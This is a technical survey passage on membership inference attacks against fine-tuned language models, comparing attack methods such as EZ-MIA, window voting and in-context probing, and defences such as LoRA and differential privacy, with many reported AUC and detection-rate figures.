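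The reason for looking at mistakes comes from how training changes a prediction. The model computes a number z for every token in its vocabulary, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. For the correct token c,

log p_c = z_c − log Σ exp(z_k),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The slope of log p_c with respect to z_c is 1 − p_c, and a training step pushes the correct token's logit up in proportion to this slope, so it barely changes tokens that the model already predicts confidently. Where the model gets the token wrong, another token is more probable, so p_c is below 0.5 and the push is above 0.5. A non-member gets no push of its own. Its probabilities change only through what the model learns from other texts, which can raise or lower them.

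Ilić and colleagues checked this on GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. Among tokens the model got wrong, fine-tuning had raised the correct token's rank 69% of the time in members and 52% in non-members. Among tokens it got right, the figures were 32% and 28%. The exact formula matters less than the choice of tokens. In a preliminary test, P / N had an AUC of 0.895, and using only the share of mispredicted tokens that had become more likely gave 0.904.

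For the main tests, they trained each model for three passes on 10,000 passages of 128 tokens and took 10,000 non-members from the same source. They updated all of GPT-2's weights but used LoRA for Llama-2 7B. The table gives the percentage of members detected at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Model and dataset | Plain loss | Loss compared with base model | SPV-MIA | EZ-MIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, WikiText | 4.1 | 5.2 | 17.5 | 66.3 |
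| GPT-2, AG News | 2.0 | 2.0 | 18.1 | 39.4 |
| GPT-2, XSum | 5.5 | 14.7 | 31.4 | 82.6 |
| Llama-2, WikiText | 1.7 | 2.5 | 5.4 | 9.4 |
| Llama-2, AG News | 1.6 | 3.8 | 15.8 | 46.7 |
| Llama-2, XSum | 1.9 | 5.5 | 5.3 | 17.6 |

SPV-MIA, which trains its reference model on text written by the target, did much worse here than the 46.9% that Fu and colleagues had reported. One likely reason is that Fu and colleagues' target models had trained for ten passes over their data, as Ran, He and colleagues point out in *LoRA-Leak* (2025). Training the reference model on the target's own text may also not help. Fu and colleagues had attributed most of their success to it, but when Ilić and colleagues gave EZ-MIA a reference model of this kind, its AUC was 0.891, against 0.895 with the unmodified base model.

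EZ-MIA performs worse on some texts than its averages suggest. On Enron emails, it identified only 1.7% to 3.4% of members at a 1% false-positive rate across four models, although its AUC was between 0.72 and 0.89. In a test on texts of varying length, the non-members it wrongly flagged averaged 94 tokens, compared with 363 for all non-members. The model mispredicts few tokens in a short text, so one or two unusual ones can determine the score. Auditors should therefore set a separate threshold for short texts.

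### Votes from short windows

Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, also examined where in a text the evidence of membership lies. They fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on synthetic textbook passages based on Khan Academy courses and compared token losses before and after. Loss fell by an average of 0.393 per token for members and 0.331 for non-members. The largest drops were on terms common throughout the dataset, so these drops occurred about equally in both groups. The clearest difference was among tokens whose loss rose after fine-tuning, where the increase was smaller for members.

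A few very large drops in loss can dominate a text's average and hide this difference. Chen and colleagues therefore slide a window along the text and compute the share of windows whose total loss is lower under the fine-tuned model than under the base model. They repeat this for ten window lengths from 2 to 40 tokens and average the shares.

For example, suppose the loss on six consecutive tokens of a member drops by 0.2, 0.2, −0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, where a negative number is a rise. For a non-member, the drops are −0.1, −0.2, 3.0, −0.1, −0.2 and −0.1, because the third token is a technical term that the model learned from other texts. The average drop is 0.12 for the member and 0.38 for the non-member, so an attack based on the average wrongly ranks the non-member as the likelier member. With overlapping windows of two tokens, the loss drops in all five of the member's windows but in only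 two of the non-member's.

Across eleven datasets, the window attack averaged an AUC of about 0.83, compared with 0.754 for the best earlier attack. On the Khan Academy texts, it identified 14.6% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, while the next best attack identified 6.1%. Voting accounted for much of the gain. When Chen and colleagues used the size of each window's drop instead of its direction, the AUC on these texts fell from 0.837 to 0.705. Without the base model for comparison, it fell to 0.569.

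The attack needs long texts and a closely related reference model. Its AUC was 0.606 on passages cut to 64 tokens and about 0.83 on passages of 512. The AUC on full-length texts was only 0.673 with the unrelated GPT-J as the reference. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Ilić and colleagues tested the other group's attack, so it is unclear which is stronger.

The attack worked much better on larger models. With the same 10,000 Khan Academy texts, the AUC rose from about 0.51 for the Pythia model with 160 million weights to 0.835 for the one with 2.8 billion. For GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights, the AUC was 0.961, and the attack identified 56.6% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. As in the fixed-data experiments on pre-training, the larger models had more capacity for the same amount of text.

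### What the model could still learn

*In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Lu, Chi and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that a model has little left to learn from a text it has already trained on. The researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2 for two passes over patients' questions and doctors' answers, then trained it briefly on a mixture of 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. The extra training lowered the loss by 0.125 on members and 0.368 on non-members.

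An outsider can't run extra training on someone else's model, so Lu and colleagues approximate it with a prompt. They put a worked example C in front of a question x and measure how much this raises the log-probability LL of the known answer y. They try several examples and keep the one that helps most:

score = smallest value over C of [LL(y | x) − LL(y | C, x)].

Suppose an answer has a log-probability of −40 on its own, and three examples raise it to −38, −35 and −39. The differences are −2, −5 and −1, so the score is −5. If the best example had raised it only to −39.5, the score would be −0.5, which is closer to zero and suggests membership.

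The examples can come from a public dataset. The attacker can also make them from the text being tested, either by hiding some of the answer's words or by having another model write a different answer. Hiding about 30% to 70% of the words worked best. If fewer are hidden, the prompt reveals the answer and helps with members as well as non-members, and if more are hidden, it helps with neither. The method only roughly predicts the effect of real training. Lu and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.55 between the two across individual texts.

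This attack doesn't need the base model, and its advantage was greatest where other attacks did poorly. On the medical conversations, it identified 17.2% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 3.4% for SPV-MIA. SPV-MIA did better on news articles, with 60.2% against 51.8%, but Lu and colleagues had given it the benefit of a reference model trained on fresh text from the same source as the target's data. In-context probing depends on how well the target learns from a prompt. On the medical data, its AUC was 0.942 for the version of Llama already trained to follow instructions and 0.763 for the plain version.

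Withholding token probabilities may not stop the attack. Lu and colleagues adapted it to a service that returns only text by estimating the probabilities from how closely the model's words match the real ones. The AUC was still 0.914 on the medical conversations, but it fell from 0.959 to 0.781 on a set of medical instructions.

### How much protection LoRA gives

Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned three models on XSum news articles, once updating all the weights and once using LoRA. The table gives the percentage of members that EZ-MIA identified.

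| Model | All weights, 1% rate | LoRA, 1% rate | All weights, 0.1% rate | LoRA, 0.1% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million weights) | 82.6 | 1.5 | 33.1 | 0.1 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 98.6 | 7.7 | 96.1 | 1.1 |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 99.0 | 17.6 | 98.1 | 4.3 |

They conclude that the training method affects leakage more than model size does. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, however, size has a large effect even when all the weights are trained. The comparison between LoRA and training all the weights also used a single LoRA configuration and the same learning rate for both methods. LoRA usually needs a higher rate, so the LoRA models may have leaked less partly because they had learned less. Later evidence suggests that LoRA protects less than the XSum results imply. On AG News, EZ-MIA identified more members from Llama-2 trained with LoRA than from GPT-2 with all weights trained.

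Chen and colleagues varied LoRA's rank, which sets the size of the added matrices. The AUC of the window attack on the Khan Academy texts was 0.578 at rank 8, 0.634 at rank 16, 0.698 at rank 32 and 0.748 at rank 64, compared with 0.837 when they trained all the weights. Perplexity fell from 3.93 at rank 8 to 3.49 for the fully trained model, and Chen and colleagues treat the higher perplexity under LoRA as a loss of quality. But 3.49 is also the perplexity they report for the fully trained model on its training texts, and on fresh texts it was 3.60. Some of the apparent loss of quality could therefore be weaker memorization, which is what a defence should achieve.

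Ran and colleagues tested whether LoRA had looked safe only because the attacks were weak. Wen and colleagues had found no leakage from LoRA in 2023, but had used a single attack. Ran and colleagues used fifteen. For five of these, they took an existing attack and used the difference between its scores from the fine-tuned model and the base model. On Llama-2 fine-tuned with LoRA for three passes on medical exam questions, this raised the AUC of Min-K%++ from 0.689 to 0.775, the best result among the attacks they tried on that model. They reported only AUCs, so it is unclear how many members these attacks would catch at a low false-positive rate.

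The location of the added matrices matters as well as their size. A transformer block has an attention part, which relates tokens to each other, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Ran and colleagues left LoRA out of two of the three feed-forward matrices in each block of Llama-2, and enlarged the remaining additions to keep the number of trained weights about the same. The highest attack AUC fell from 0.765 to 0.620 on AG News and from 0.775 to 0.654 on the exam questions. The model performed slightly worse on news and moderately worse on the exam questions, perhaps because those matrices held the medical knowledge it needed.

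Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, also weakened the attacks. At a rate of 95%, it lowered the best AUC by up to 0.154 without much harm to the model. Penalizing large weights, a standard remedy for overfitting, had no effect on the attacks.

### Passes and the generalization gap

All these attacks are designed to isolate what a model learned from a particular text, apart from what it learned about the whole domain. The generalization gap excludes what the model learned about the domain, because that lowers the loss on both fresh and training texts. The gap is therefore the most direct measure of how much a fine-tuned model learned from its particular training texts.

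The gap and the success of attacks both grow with repeated passes. When Ilić and colleagues trained all the weights of GPT-2 XL on XSum, the gap widened after each pass, and EZ-MIA caught 54.1% of members after one pass and 90.2% after three, at a 1% false-positive rate. Three measurements are too few to establish a close relationship, but Ran and colleagues found the same pattern over ten passes with three models and three datasets. By the tenth pass, the best AUC on some models was close to 1.0, but the loss on fresh text had already begun to rise, so a careful developer would have stopped earlier. Ran and colleagues regard three passes as more realistic.

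Membership inference works less well when a model is fine-tuned on more data. When Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights on Wikipedia text, the AUC of EZ-MIA fell from 0.870 with 10,000 passages to 0.797 with 50,000 and 0.724 with 250,000. As the dataset grew, each passage made up a smaller part of what the model had learned.

The gap is a poor guide for comparing one dataset with another. The table shows Ran and colleagues' results for Llama-2 after three passes.

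| Dataset | Gap in loss | AUC, plain loss | AUC, best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.059 | 0.648 | 0.765 |
| Medical exam questions | 0.021 | 0.600 | 0.775 |
| Chatbot conversations | 0.007 | 0.530 | 0.721 |

The plain loss attack works better when the gap is larger, because it detects only a difference in average loss. The best attack does almost as well on the chatbot conversations as on AG News, although the gap for the conversations is about an eighth as large.

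The contrast is even sharper in Chen and colleagues' data. Their Pythia model had a perplexity of 5.98 on the synthetic stories it trained on and 6.35 on unseen ones, a loss gap of 0.059, and the window attack had an AUC of 0.808. On XSum, the perplexities were 9.17 and 9.23, a loss gap of only 0.007, but the AUC was higher, at 0.903.

A likely explanation is that fine-tuning on XSum changed the model very little. Perplexity on unseen XSum articles fell only from 9.71 to 9.23, while on unseen stories it fell from 9.63 to 6.35. If the loss on unseen texts hardly moves, a comparison with the base model can reveal even a tiny additional drop on members. The size of the gap then matters less than how it compares with the usual variation in that change from text to text. This also makes it less puzzling that Fu and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.90 for LLaMA on news summaries with a gap of just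 0.011. Training data may therefore be at risk even when a developer sees almost no gap.

The gap is also an average over texts, some of which may be more exposed than others. Lu and colleagues divided a fine-tuning set into ten parts and trained on them in a fixed order. With a constant learning rate, the last parts were the easiest to identify because fewer later updates had overwritten them. When the learning rate first rose and then fell towards zero, the most exposed parts were those used partway through training, since the final updates were too small to have much effect.

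### Prompts and fine-tuning compared again

In 2024, Duan, Dziedzic and colleagues found that prompts leaked far more than fine-tuning did. They attacked both with the same simple score, the model's confidence in the correct label, and used no reference model.

Using one score for both prompting and fine-tuning puts attacks on fine-tuning at a disadvantage. When a prompt has only four demonstrations, each can raise the model's confidence enough to stand out from ordinary differences in difficulty between texts. One example among hundreds in a fine-tuning set usually has a smaller effect, which those differences can hide. Comparing the fine-tuned model with the base model removes much of this variation. A better attack can catch far more members. In the table for EZ-MIA, plain loss caught 2.0% of members on GPT-2 fine-tuned on AG News, while EZ-MIA caught 39.4%.

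The newer figures could support ranking either fine-tuning or prompting as the one that leaks more. Duan, Dziedzic and colleagues' attack on GPT-2 XL caught between 1.9% and 27.2% of the demonstrations in prompts, depending on the task, at a 0.1% false-positive rate. At the same rate, EZ-MIA caught 96.1% of members when Ilić and colleagues trained all of GPT-2 XL's weights on XSum, and 1.1% when they used LoRA. Full fine-tuning would therefore appear to leak much more than prompting, and LoRA less.

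Neither conclusion is reliable, because the experiments differ in almost everything except the model. Duan, Dziedzic and colleagues trained only the last layer and a new classification head, using 512 labelled examples for AG News, and their attacker saw the probability of a single label. Ilić and colleagues trained on 10,000 passages, and their attacker saw the probability of all 128 tokens in each. The longer passages give an attacker much more evidence, but the smaller training set should give each example more influence on the model.

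Results for the same model vary widely even between studies of fine-tuning. Ilić et al. and Chen et al. both trained all the weights of GPT-2 for three passes on 10,000 texts, and both tested an attack that compares the fine-tuned model's average loss with the base model's. Ilić et al. obtained an AUC of 0.810 on WikiText, while Chen et al. obtained 0.505 on the Khan Academy texts. Chen et al. used longer texts and half the learning rate. If such choices can determine whether an attack finds a clear signal or none, comparing a prompt result from one study with a fine-tuning result from another cannot establish which method leaks more.

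Attacks on prompts have also improved, and Brainwash is among the stronger ones. A fair comparison of fine-tuning and prompting would use the same model and private examples for both, match their accuracy on the task, and test each with a strong attack and a suitable reference. The reference would be the base model for the fine-tuned model, and the same model without the prompt for the prompted one.

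The percentage caught also doesn't measure how many people are exposed, because that depends on the size of the dataset. An attack that catches 22.2% of the demonstrations in a four-example prompt identifies about one person. An attack that catches 39.4% of 10,000 fine-tuning texts identifies nearly 4,000 of them, even though the risk to each individual may be similar.

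## Private fine-tuning and closeness to the pre-training data, 2026

Defences such as LoRA and dropout weaken the attacks researchers have tried against them, but a better attack can overcome these defences. Differential privacy adds randomness to training, which limits how well any attack can work, including future ones.

### What ε limits

Let D and D′ be two fine-tuning sets that differ in one record. A training algorithm M satisfies differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible finished models,

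Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The number δ is a small allowance for failure. Suppose D contains the record x and D′ does not, and let S be all the models on which some attack flags x. The left side is then the attack's true-positive rate, and the probability on the right is its false-positive rate. If we ignore δ, this gives TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR. Applying the same inequality to the models on which the attack does not flag x gives 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR). Together, these limit the AUC to at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

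| ε | e^ε | Highest possible TPR at a 1% false-positive rate | Highest possible AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.1% | 0.525 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.7% | 0.731 |
| 3 | 20.1 | 20.1% | 0.953 |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 0.9997 |

At ε = 8, a common choice in research, the differential privacy guarantee rules out almost no membership inference attacks, so only experiments can show whether training at that level protects the data.

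### Clipping and noise

The usual algorithm changes ordinary training in two places:

1. Draw a random batch of examples and compute a separate gradient g for each.
2. Clip the gradients. If g is longer than a fixed length C, multiply it by C/‖g‖.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
4. Divide by the batch size, update the weights, and repeat.

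With C = 0.1, a gradient of length 2.0 shrinks to length 0.1, while one of length 0.05 stays as it is. Adding or removing one example can therefore move the sum by at most 0.1, and the noise hides a shift of that size. Each update reveals a little more about the training data, so a developer who wants more updates for the same ε has to raise σ. The length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of trained weights, so it is about 32 times longer for a billion weights than for a million. This is one reason to combine the method with LoRA, which trains far fewer weights.

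The developer also chooses what counts as one record. If a record is a 256-token chunk and a patient's notes fill 100 chunks, the guarantee for the patient is roughly 100 times weaker, so an ε of 0.1 becomes about 10.

### Starting from a public model

Private training from scratch usually produces poor models. *Position* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022) gives an example from image recognition. The best private models trained only on ImageNet reached about 39% accuracy at ε = 8, while a model pre-trained without privacy on four billion web images and then fine-tuned privately reached 86.8% at ε = 1.

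Tramèr and colleagues object to calling such models private, because the guarantee does not cover the pre-training data. People may have put that data online for another purpose, or someone else may have posted it without their knowledge. Tramèr and colleagues also doubt that the usual tests show much about sensitive data. Researchers often fine-tune on CIFAR-10, for instance, whose categories are all in ImageNet too, while hospital records may look much less like the web.

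The privacy guarantee holds even if the base model was trained on similar or identical text, because it compares two fine-tuning runs that start from the same base model. If a patient's letter is both on a public website and in a hospital's fine-tuning data, private fine-tuning limits what an attacker can learn about the hospital's use of the letter, but the base model may still reproduce it. The guarantee is only an upper limit on leakage, and how close the actual leakage comes to that limit may depend on what the base model learned in pre-training.

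### Three degrees of closeness

To measure this, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, privately fine-tuned seven Pythia and GPT-Neo models, all pre-trained on the Pile. They used six datasets:

- **Overlapping:** books from the part of the Pile that the models had trained on.
- **Similar:** books, computer code and Enron emails from the Pile's held-out part.
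- **Different:** SAMSum, a set of chat dialogues with summaries, and German Wikipedia.

Marek and colleagues compared four ways of fine-tuning. For the Pythia model with a billion weights, they trained all the weights, only the last layer (100 million weights), LoRA matrices (1 million) or a prefix (130 million). Prefix tuning works like a soft prompt, except that it adds trained vectors at every attention layer instead of only at the input. For each dataset and privacy level, they chose training settings that gave the four methods similar losses on fresh text.

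The main attack was RMIA with a single reference model, which the attacker fine-tuned in the same way as the target but on another portion of the same dataset. A weaker attacker had only the public base model as a reference.

The stronger attacker had an average AUC of 0.78 on similar and overlapping data and 0.73 on different data against the billion-weight Pythia model at ε = 8. Overlapping books leaked no more than held-out ones, with AUCs of 0.76 and 0.77. Marek and colleagues concluded that the risk comes from the fine-tuning data being close to the pre-training data, even if the model has not seen the same texts before.

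The base model had kept little trace of the overlapping books, which helps explain the comparison of books. Before fine-tuning, its loss was 2.997 on the overlapping books and 3.011 on the held-out ones. The attacker's reference model also started from this base model, which cancels most of any remaining trace. When Marek and colleagues removed the noise and used the base model as the reference, the overlapping books leaked slightly more, with an average AUC of 0.98 compared with 0.94.

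### How general the pattern is

The averages combine methods with very different results. The table gives the stronger attacker's AUC at ε = 8, first on data unlike the pre-training data and then on similar data, which includes the overlapping books.

| Model | Prefix | LoRA | All weights | Last layer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.63 → 0.70 | 0.59 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.95 | 0.93 → 0.96 | 0.77 → 0.84 |
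| Pythia 160M | 0.57 → 0.71 | 0.59 → 0.71 | 0.86 → 0.94 | 0.82 → 0.87 | 0.71 → 0.81 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.67 → 0.67 | 0.79 → 0.92 | 0.99 → 0.99 | 0.88 → 1.00 | 0.83 → 0.90 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.63 → 0.90 | 0.64 → 0.71 | 0.77 → 0.80 | 0.87 → 0.70 | 0.73 → 0.78 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.81 → 0.68 | 0.81 → 0.98 | 1.00 → 0.99 | 0.95 → 1.00 | 0.89 → 0.91 |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 0.51 → 0.53 | 0.56 → 0.51 | 0.75 → 0.86 | 0.97 → 1.00 | 0.70 → 0.72 |
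| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 0.50 → 0.52 | 0.87 → 0.79 | 1.00 → 0.93 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.84 → 0.81 |

Closeness to the pre-training data seems to raise the risk more often than not, but it does not predict the result for a particular model and method. The AUC was higher on similar data in 19 of the 28 combinations of model and method, and the average AUC was higher in six of the seven models. Prefix tuning leaked far more on similar data in the billion-weight Pythia model, but less in the next larger one. Training the last layer leaked less on similar data in the billion-weight model, but at least as much in the other six.

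The weaker attacker's results are more consistent. With the base model as the reference, all four methods leaked more on similar data in the billion-weight Pythia model, but the average AUC rose only from 0.51 to 0.55.

The comparison includes only two "different" datasets, so one of them can determine the result. On the same Pythia model, the stronger attacker's average AUC was 0.78 on SAMSum, the same as on similar data, and 0.67 on German Wikipedia, so the whole gap between similar and different data came from German Wikipedia. On the 410-million-weight model, German Wikipedia leaked more than SAMSum (0.91 against 0.76), although it is much further from the Pile by Marek and colleagues' distance measure.

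Training settings also have a large effect on AUC. In a separate search over settings, LoRA on German Wikipedia had an AUC of 0.77 at ε = 8, compared with 0.59 for the same model in the main results. This difference of 0.18 is more than three times the average gap between similar and different data. The model in the search had also learned more, with a perplexity of 14.3 instead of 15.4.

Some models had broken or had learned almost nothing useful. At ε = 8, GPT-Neo 1.3B with a trained prefix had a loss above 11 on every dataset. Assigning equal probability to every token in its vocabulary would give a loss of about 10.8, so the model was useless, and the AUCs near 0.5 in that row are not evidence that it was safe. In Pythia 1B, private fine-tuning lowered the average loss on unseen SAMSum dialogues from 2.75 to 2.46. On the datasets similar to the pre-training data, the loss stayed within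 0.03 of the base model's, so a developer would have had little reason to fine-tune on them. Tramèr and colleagues had raised a similar objection to earlier tests.

Marek and colleagues did not isolate a mechanism. A model that already predicts a kind of text well may have few general patterns left to learn from more of it, so a larger share of what it learns is specific to individual texts. This would fit the finding that news articles were easy to detect in a model that fine-tuning had barely changed.

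### Scores above the theoretical limit

At ε = 0.1, no attack should have an AUC much above 0.525. But against the billion-weight Pythia model, the stronger attacker averaged 0.61 on data unlike the pre-training data and 0.64 on data similar to it. It reached 0.80 on computer code when all the weights were fine-tuned. If the training met its guarantee, something other than the membership of single chunks must have contributed to these scores.

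Long documents are one possible cause. The limit assumes that each 256-token chunk had an independent chance of being a member. If the split kept all of a book's chunks together, the model could learn the book's names and style from many chunks, and the single-chunk limit would not apply.

The members and non-members may also have differed in other ways. When Marek and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-Neo 1.3B on Enron emails with LoRA, Min-K% had the same AUC, 0.57, without noise, at ε = 8 and at ε = 0.1. Leakage from fine-tuning should shrink as noise increases, so a constant score suggests a difference between the two groups of emails. An error in the private training could also explain some of the results.

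Whatever caused this may also have inflated the scores at ε = 8, where the theoretical limit is too high to reveal a problem. That possibility weakens the case for Marek and colleagues' advice that developers need an ε below 0.1. With the base model as the reference, the average AUC on that Pythia model was already no higher than 0.55 at ε = 8.

### Planted secrets

Marek and colleagues also put a sequence of ten tokens in front of 1% of the fine-tuning texts. They then compared the model's loss on the planted sequence with its loss on 256 alternatives that it had never seen, and ranked them. The result is the exposure,

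exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the planted sequence).

The exposure is about 8 if the planted sequence ranks first and averages 1.44 if the model has not memorized it.

After fine-tuning on similar data without noise, random sequences had an average exposure of 7.4 with prefix tuning, 6.0 with training all the weights, 3.0 with LoRA and 2.3 with training the last layer. At ε = 8, exposure fell to between 1.5 and 1.8 for every method, and was no higher for similar data than for different data. The test uses no reference model, so it may miss weak memorization that RMIA would find. Still, these results do not support the paper's claim that extraction remains a significant threat at ε = 8.

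When Marek and colleagues trained all the weights on similar data, the exposure of random sequences was higher under stricter privacy, at 3.7 for ε = 0.1 and 1.6 for ε = 8. Stricter privacy should not make a secret easier to find, although the guarantee does not strictly rule this out, because it covers a single text and the same tokens recurred in many.

### Whether LoRA protects

Studies of LoRA without added noise disagree about how much it leaks. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) reports that GPT-2 and Llama 3 models fine-tuned with LoRA copied almost none of their training text. But membership can be detectable even when copying is not, as the LiRA experiments on pre-trained models showed. Ilić and colleagues did measure membership. At a 1% false-positive rate, their attack on Llama-2 fine-tuned with LoRA identified 17.6% of members on XSum and 46.7% on AG News. Ran and colleagues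 reached AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78 on the same model.

Marek and colleagues' results suggest that such figures depend heavily on the attacker's reference model. The table gives the AUC of RMIA against the one-billion-parameter Pythia model after LoRA fine-tuning without noise.

| Fine-tuning data | Reference tuned on the same kind of data | Base model as reference |
|---|---|---|
| SAMSum | 0.86 | 0.51 |
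| German Wikipedia | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Held-out books | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Computer code | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Enron emails | 1.00 | 0.98 |

An auditor with only the base model as a reference would conclude that LoRA leaks nothing on SAMSum. This is probably because the base model, unlike a reference tuned on other SAMSum dialogues, could not correct for what the target had learned about the format of the dialogues. LoRA did offer some protection against an attacker with only the base model, who reached an AUC of 0.94 on SAMSum when Marek and colleagues trained all the weights.

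Ran and colleagues had found the opposite, that the base model was a better reference than a tuned one. But they tuned their reference on a different news dataset from the target's, whereas Marek and colleagues used another portion of the target's dataset. A hospital's own auditor could easily build the stronger reference, but an outsider would need notes much like the hospital's.

The same distinction matters when the developer adds noise. Ran and colleagues combined LoRA with differential privacy and found that their best attack fell to an AUC of 0.51 to 0.54 for every ε from 0.1 to 10. They called the defence nearly perfect but impractical, because training took 7 to 31 times as long and the loss on fresh news text rose from 1.10 to 1.22 even at ε = 10. Their attacks used the base model as the reference. Marek and colleagues' weaker attacker did about as badly against LoRA at ε = 8, with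 AUCs of 0.51 to 0.56. Their stronger attacker reached 0.59 to 0.74 on the billion-weight model and averaged 0.98 for similar data on the next larger model.

Marek and colleagues recommend LoRA as the best compromise between privacy and quality. On computer code at ε = 8, membership inference had an AUC of 0.60 against LoRA and 0.83 against full fine-tuning at the same perplexity. That supports choosing LoRA over full fine-tuning, but LoRA with a large ε can still leave members easy to identify (AUC 0.98).

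### Four audits

When a text could have entered a model at two stages, an audit has to specify which stage it is testing. If a patient finds that a hospital's model can reproduce their data, the source may be the hospital's records, the web pages used to pre-train the base model, or both. Marek and colleagues extend the membership game with two coin flips, which decide separately whether the text x enters pre-training and whether it enters fine-tuning. They define four audits. The last column below follows from the definition of differential privacy when only the fine-tuning is private.

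| Audit | Models the attacker has | What the attacker tries to find out | Does ε limit success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Base | Whether x was in pre-training | No |
| Adaptation | Fine-tuned | Whether x was in fine-tuning, without knowing about pre-training | Yes, if the coin flips are independent |
| Joint | Both | Whether x was in fine-tuning, knowing whether it was in pre-training | Yes |
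| Joint, linked data | Both | Whether x was in both datasets or in neither | No |
| Pre-training after adaptation | Both | Whether x was in pre-training, knowing it was not in fine-tuning | No |

The two joint rows are versions of one audit. In the linked version, the attacker can succeed entirely because of what the base model memorized, so success does not show that the fine-tuning leaked. The adaptation audit can fail similarly outside the game. A hospital's fine-tuning texts may be more likely than other texts to appear on the web, and an attacker without the base model could then mistake traces of pre-training for fine-tuning.

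To test whether models still reproduce pre-training data after fine-tuning, Marek and colleagues took 505 sequences that a larger Pythia model had memorized and counted how many the fine-tuned billion-weight model completed word for word. The count usually stayed above 460, whichever method and ε they used, except with prefix tuning, where it fell to about 430 (85%) at ε = 0.1. Some of that drop may reflect general damage to the model, because a prefix trained with so much noise also raised its loss on fresh books from 3.01 to 3.39.

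## One training pipeline compared stage by stage, 2026

In the experiments described so far, AUCs range from about 0.5 for most pre-training text to above 0.9 for some fine-tuning sets and prompts. These results don't establish how much the stage at which a model sees a text affects how easily an attacker can detect it, because the experiments also differed in almost everything else. The pre-training tests mostly used Pythia models and the Pile. The fine-tuning tests used GPT-2 or Llama, smaller and more uniform datasets, and attackers who could compare the target with its base model. The attackers' access also varied, and Wu and Cao point out that some studies described as "black-box" give the attacker part of the training data.

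The benchmarks also differed in their non-members, which some pre-training benchmarks took from later years and others from held-out files. DETCON, a benchmark for fine-tuning, uses models' answers instead of training texts. It counts the fine-tuned model's answers as members and the original model's as non-members, so a detector can succeed by recognizing the style that fine-tuning produced.

Shi and colleagues built OLMo-Detect to remove most of these differences. They took members from every stage of OLMo 2's training and ran the same 18 attacks on the finished, instruction-tuned models, which have 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion weights.

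### Matching members and non-members

The benchmark covers nine sources. Four come from pre-training (web pages, academic papers, mathematical web pages and code), two from mid-training (school mathematics problems and question-and-answer forums), and three from post-training (example answers, preference pairs and reinforcement-learning problems). Each source provides about 217,000 tokens of member texts and the same amount of non-member texts, which is between 110 and 1,040 texts of each.

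Shi and colleagues chose the non-members first. Some of the text that the OLMo 2 developers left unused had failed a quality test, so a random sample of it would have been of lower quality than the training data. For sources with such a test, Shi and colleagues took non-members from just below the cut-off and members from just above it. For example, the developers kept forum questions with at least three votes whose answers had at least five, so a typical non-member had a question with two votes or an answer with four.

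The benchmark limited each non-member's overlap with the training data to 20% of the text's 13-token sequences. No candidate research preprint or mathematical proof met this limit, so the benchmark omits both kinds of text. The remaining non-members had an average overlap of 5.3%.

A program chose the members by starting with a random selection and trying ten million swaps, mostly keeping those that brought word frequencies and dates closer to the non-members'. For academic papers, the average dates ended up one day apart. As a final check, Shi and colleagues trained a blind baseline on word counts alone. Its AUC was between 0.48 and 0.52 on every source.

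The blind baseline can detect differences in vocabulary but not in word order or layout, and it had few texts to learn from. The preference pairs need particular caution because no unused pairs existed. Shi and colleagues instead took unused prompts, then generated and rated new answers using the developers' method. Those answers may differ from the originals in ways that word counts don't show.

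### Scores by stage

The table gives AUCs for eight of the attacks, averaged over the four model sizes. The last column is the percentage of members caught at a 5% false-positive rate.

| Attack | Pre-training | Mid-training | Post-training | Average | Members caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with zlib | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 28% |
| DC-PDD (corrects for common tokens) | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 26% |
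| Min-K% | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 26% |
| Plain loss | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 25% |
| CAMIA | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 24% |
| Neighbourhood | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 12% |
| Min-K%++ | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 12% |
| ReCaLL | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 8% |

The best result came from one of the oldest methods, the comparison with zlib that Carlini and colleagues used on GPT-2. Its lead over DC-PDD is uncertain because their 95% confidence intervals overlap. At a 5% false-positive rate, the zlib comparison identified 13% of members from pre-training, 41% from mid-training and 29% from post-training.

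ReCaLL, which had the highest score on WikiMIA, did worse than guessing. On the school mathematics problems its AUC was 0.10, so it ranked the member below the non-member in about 90% of pairs. Shi and colleagues suggest that these problems are so rigidly formatted that the unfamiliar text ReCaLL prepends acts as a demonstration and helps the model predict members instead of disturbing its predictions.

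Labelled examples gave little advantage. A version of CAMIA trained on known members and non-members from the same source also averaged 0.68, but the average fell to 0.61 when the training examples came from the other eight sources. An auditor with labels for one kind of text cannot assume that a detector trained on them will work on another kind.

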